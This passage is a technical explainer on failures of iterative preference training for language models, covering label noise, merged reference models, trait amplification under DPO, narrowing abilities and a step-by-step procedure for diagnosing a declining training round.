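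$$\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad \alpha_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t\alpha_t=1.$$

A short training run on preference pairs sets the weights $\alpha_t$ for merging the earlier policies, which stay frozen. An extra term discourages putting all the weight on one model. The merged reference gave a third-round win rate of 38.8% with the learned weights, compared with 31.6% with equal weights. Unlike the usual reference model, the merged one keeps some of the penalty for moving away from earlier models.

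The team repeated the experiment with different shares of swapped labels. Here GPT-4.1-nano compared each model's answers with those of the model before preference training, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
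| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The model did not decline when no labels were swapped, so the errors were necessary for the decline. But their rate did not change between rounds. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, the model improved in the second round and got worse in the third. The factor $2a-1$ predicts that a 10% error rate removes a fifth of the push towards better answers, which should slow improvement but not reverse it. The formula fits the results better at 50%, where the model barely changed, and at 70%, where it declined steadily.

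The third-round drop at 10% is only 1.8 points on 1,000 test prompts, which could be noise. The length-controlled rate fell more, however, which suggests that at least part of the drop is real. UltraRM's average score for the policy's answers also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. Overoptimisation would have kept that score rising, so the policy was not simply exploiting UltraRM's weaknesses.

The merged reference also helped by 6.9 points when no labels were swapped, so it does more than correct for noise. A version of DPO that allows for random label errors reached 65.9% at the 10% swap rate without any merging. Cleaner labels, a loss that accounts for errors and a different reference model each improved on plain iterative DPO, so the decline may not have a single cause. It seems to require both wrong labels and a training loop that builds on their effects.

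### Habits that grow without a judge

A self-training loop can push a model further in one direction even if nobody judges quality. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then trained them repeatedly on their own output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

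Supervised fine-tuning rarely amplified traits, which mostly persisted or faded. Each round trained the initial model afresh to imitate the latest model's output. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification in the chat setting was also fragile. One run started from 24 examples of superstitious optimism and amplified the trait, but adding two more examples made the trait fade. Repeating an amplifying run with ten new random seeds never reproduced the increase.

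DPO, by contrast, reliably amplified traits under a wide range of settings when each round continued training the previous round's model, and in some runs the traits reached an extreme. The chosen answer always came from the previous round's model and the rejected one from the initial model. When each round instead started training from the initial model, the amplification mostly disappeared. Traits still grew when large datasets were combined with a constant learning rate, but they stopped growing after the second round.

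A simple model shows why the starting point matters so much. Let $s$ be the strength of the trait relative to the initial model. The chosen and rejected answers differ by $s$, so assume that training adds $k\,s$ to whichever model it starts from:

$$s_{t+1}=(1+k)\,s_t\ \text{ when continuing},\qquad s_{t+1}=k\,s_t\ \text{ when restarting}.$$

With $k=0.5$ and a starting strength of 1, the trait's strength over three rounds is 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 when training continues, but 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13 when it restarts. Continuing amplifies the trait for any positive $k$, while restarting amplifies it only if $k$ is above 1. More data and a constant learning rate both increase $k$, which would explain the exception. The model leaves out whatever stopped the growth after the second round.

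High learning rates produced more amplification but less coherent answers. At more moderate learning rates, coherence scores stayed fairly high, although sentences became very short by the fourth round in the mystical-tone example. A quality score can therefore fail to reflect a change in style that is obvious from the number of words per sentence.

These pairs are artificial, since real judges don't always prefer the newest model's answers. But Temporal Self-Rewarding builds many of its pairs in nearly the same way, with a chosen answer from the current model and a rejected one from the initial model. Even if the judge is right about every pair, the two sets of answers will differ in habits unrelated to quality, and DPO may strengthen those too. Restarting from the initial model would limit this effect, but it would also lose useful gains, as in the experiments with retrained reward models.

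### Better scores, narrower abilities

A self-training loop can also improve what its judge rewards while damaging something the judge doesn't measure. *Progress or Regress?* calls this *self-improvement reversal*. In its experiments, benchmark scores rose, but the models' outputs became less diverse, as mentioned earlier, and the models did worse on problems unlike those they had trained on. According to Lin, the same work found larger gains on easier problems than on hard ones.

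Suppose a model solves each of ten problems half the time. After training, it solves six of them every time and the other four never. Its average accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but the number of problems it can solve at all has fallen from ten to six. The training that raised average accuracy has also left no problem with both correct and incorrect answers, so a loop that needs both to form preference pairs stalls in the next round.

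In Fu and Xue's third round, the win rate fell by 1.8 points on prompts like those in training. It fell more on prompts from UltraFeedback, which were outside the training data, dropping from 57.4% to 51.1%, below its first-round level of 54.2%. More accurate labels on the training prompts would not necessarily reveal such a loss, because none of the training pairs test the ability being lost.

### Finding the cause

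The best way to tell these explanations apart is to repeat the failing round and change one thing at a time. That requires saving the model, prompts, sampled answers and labels from every round. If the policy is its own judge, changing the starting model also changes the judge, so every variant has to use a frozen copy of the judge from the failing round, except where the test replaces the judge.

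1. **Measure outside the loop.** Test the saved models on the same prompts with an evaluator that took no part in training, and include some skills that the loop does not target. Then repeat the failing round unchanged with new random seeds, to see how much the result varies.
2. **Relabel the same pairs.** Have a better judge label the pairs from the failing round and an earlier one. Comparing its labels with the original ones gives the pair accuracy of both rounds without any training. Then train on the corrected labels from the same starting model.
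3. **Replace the prompts.** Use new prompts of the same kind and difficulty, with the original judge.
4. **Restart from an earlier model.** Let that model write its own answers to the same prompts, then train it with the same judge and settings.

| Change to the failing round | If the decline disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds only | It was chance, or training is unstable | It is repeatable |
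| Better labels | Wrong labels were part of the cause | Labels are probably not the main cause, unless both judges share a bias |
| New prompts | The loop had overused or exhausted the old prompts | Repetition is probably not the main cause |
| Earlier starting model | The later model's condition was part of the cause | The judge, prompts or settings fail for both models |

Relabelling alone is an incomplete test, because the original judge also chose which answers went into each pair. If it picked two equally good answers, no label can make that pair useful. A better judge should therefore also choose new pairs from all the saved answers. If the new pairs help but new labels alone do not, the old judge was missing real differences between answers. If neither helps, the answers may have become too alike, or there may be another cause.

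When training has plateaued, gains after restarting from an earlier model do not prove that the later model is damaged, because the earlier model usually has more room to improve. The gains are more informative when the failing round made the model clearly worse, since a lack of room to improve would not cause a decline.

More than one change can remove the decline. In Fu and Xue's experiment, a different reference model removed it, and clean labels would have too. Either change works because the causes produce the decline together, so the best one to remove may be the easiest.

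In a hypothetical loop, a fixed outside reward model serves as the judge. The policy's win rate on 805 prompts starts at 20%, rises to 25% after the first round and 28% after the second, then falls to 22% after the third. Two repeats of the third round give 21% and 23%, so a single unlucky run does not explain the fall. A stronger judge agrees with 70% of the labels in both the second and third rounds. Training on the stronger judge's labels instead gives 23%, and using new prompts gives 22%. Neither result differs clearly from the original 22%.

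The team then restarts training from the first-round model, which reaches 28% with the same prompts, judge and settings that failed in the third round. A model can evidently still learn from this judge. In tests outside the loop, accuracy in mathematics was 60% after the first round, 52% after the second and 41% after the third, so the damage had begun while the win rate was still rising.

Most likely, the second round had already moved the policy too far, and the third made it worse. The team can check by repeating the third round from the second-round model with half as many training steps. If the win rate reaches 29% and the mathematics score stays at 52%, the full-length third round caused the decline, and buying a better judge would not have been the right fix. If the win rate still falls, the team can go back to the first-round model and try a shorter second round.
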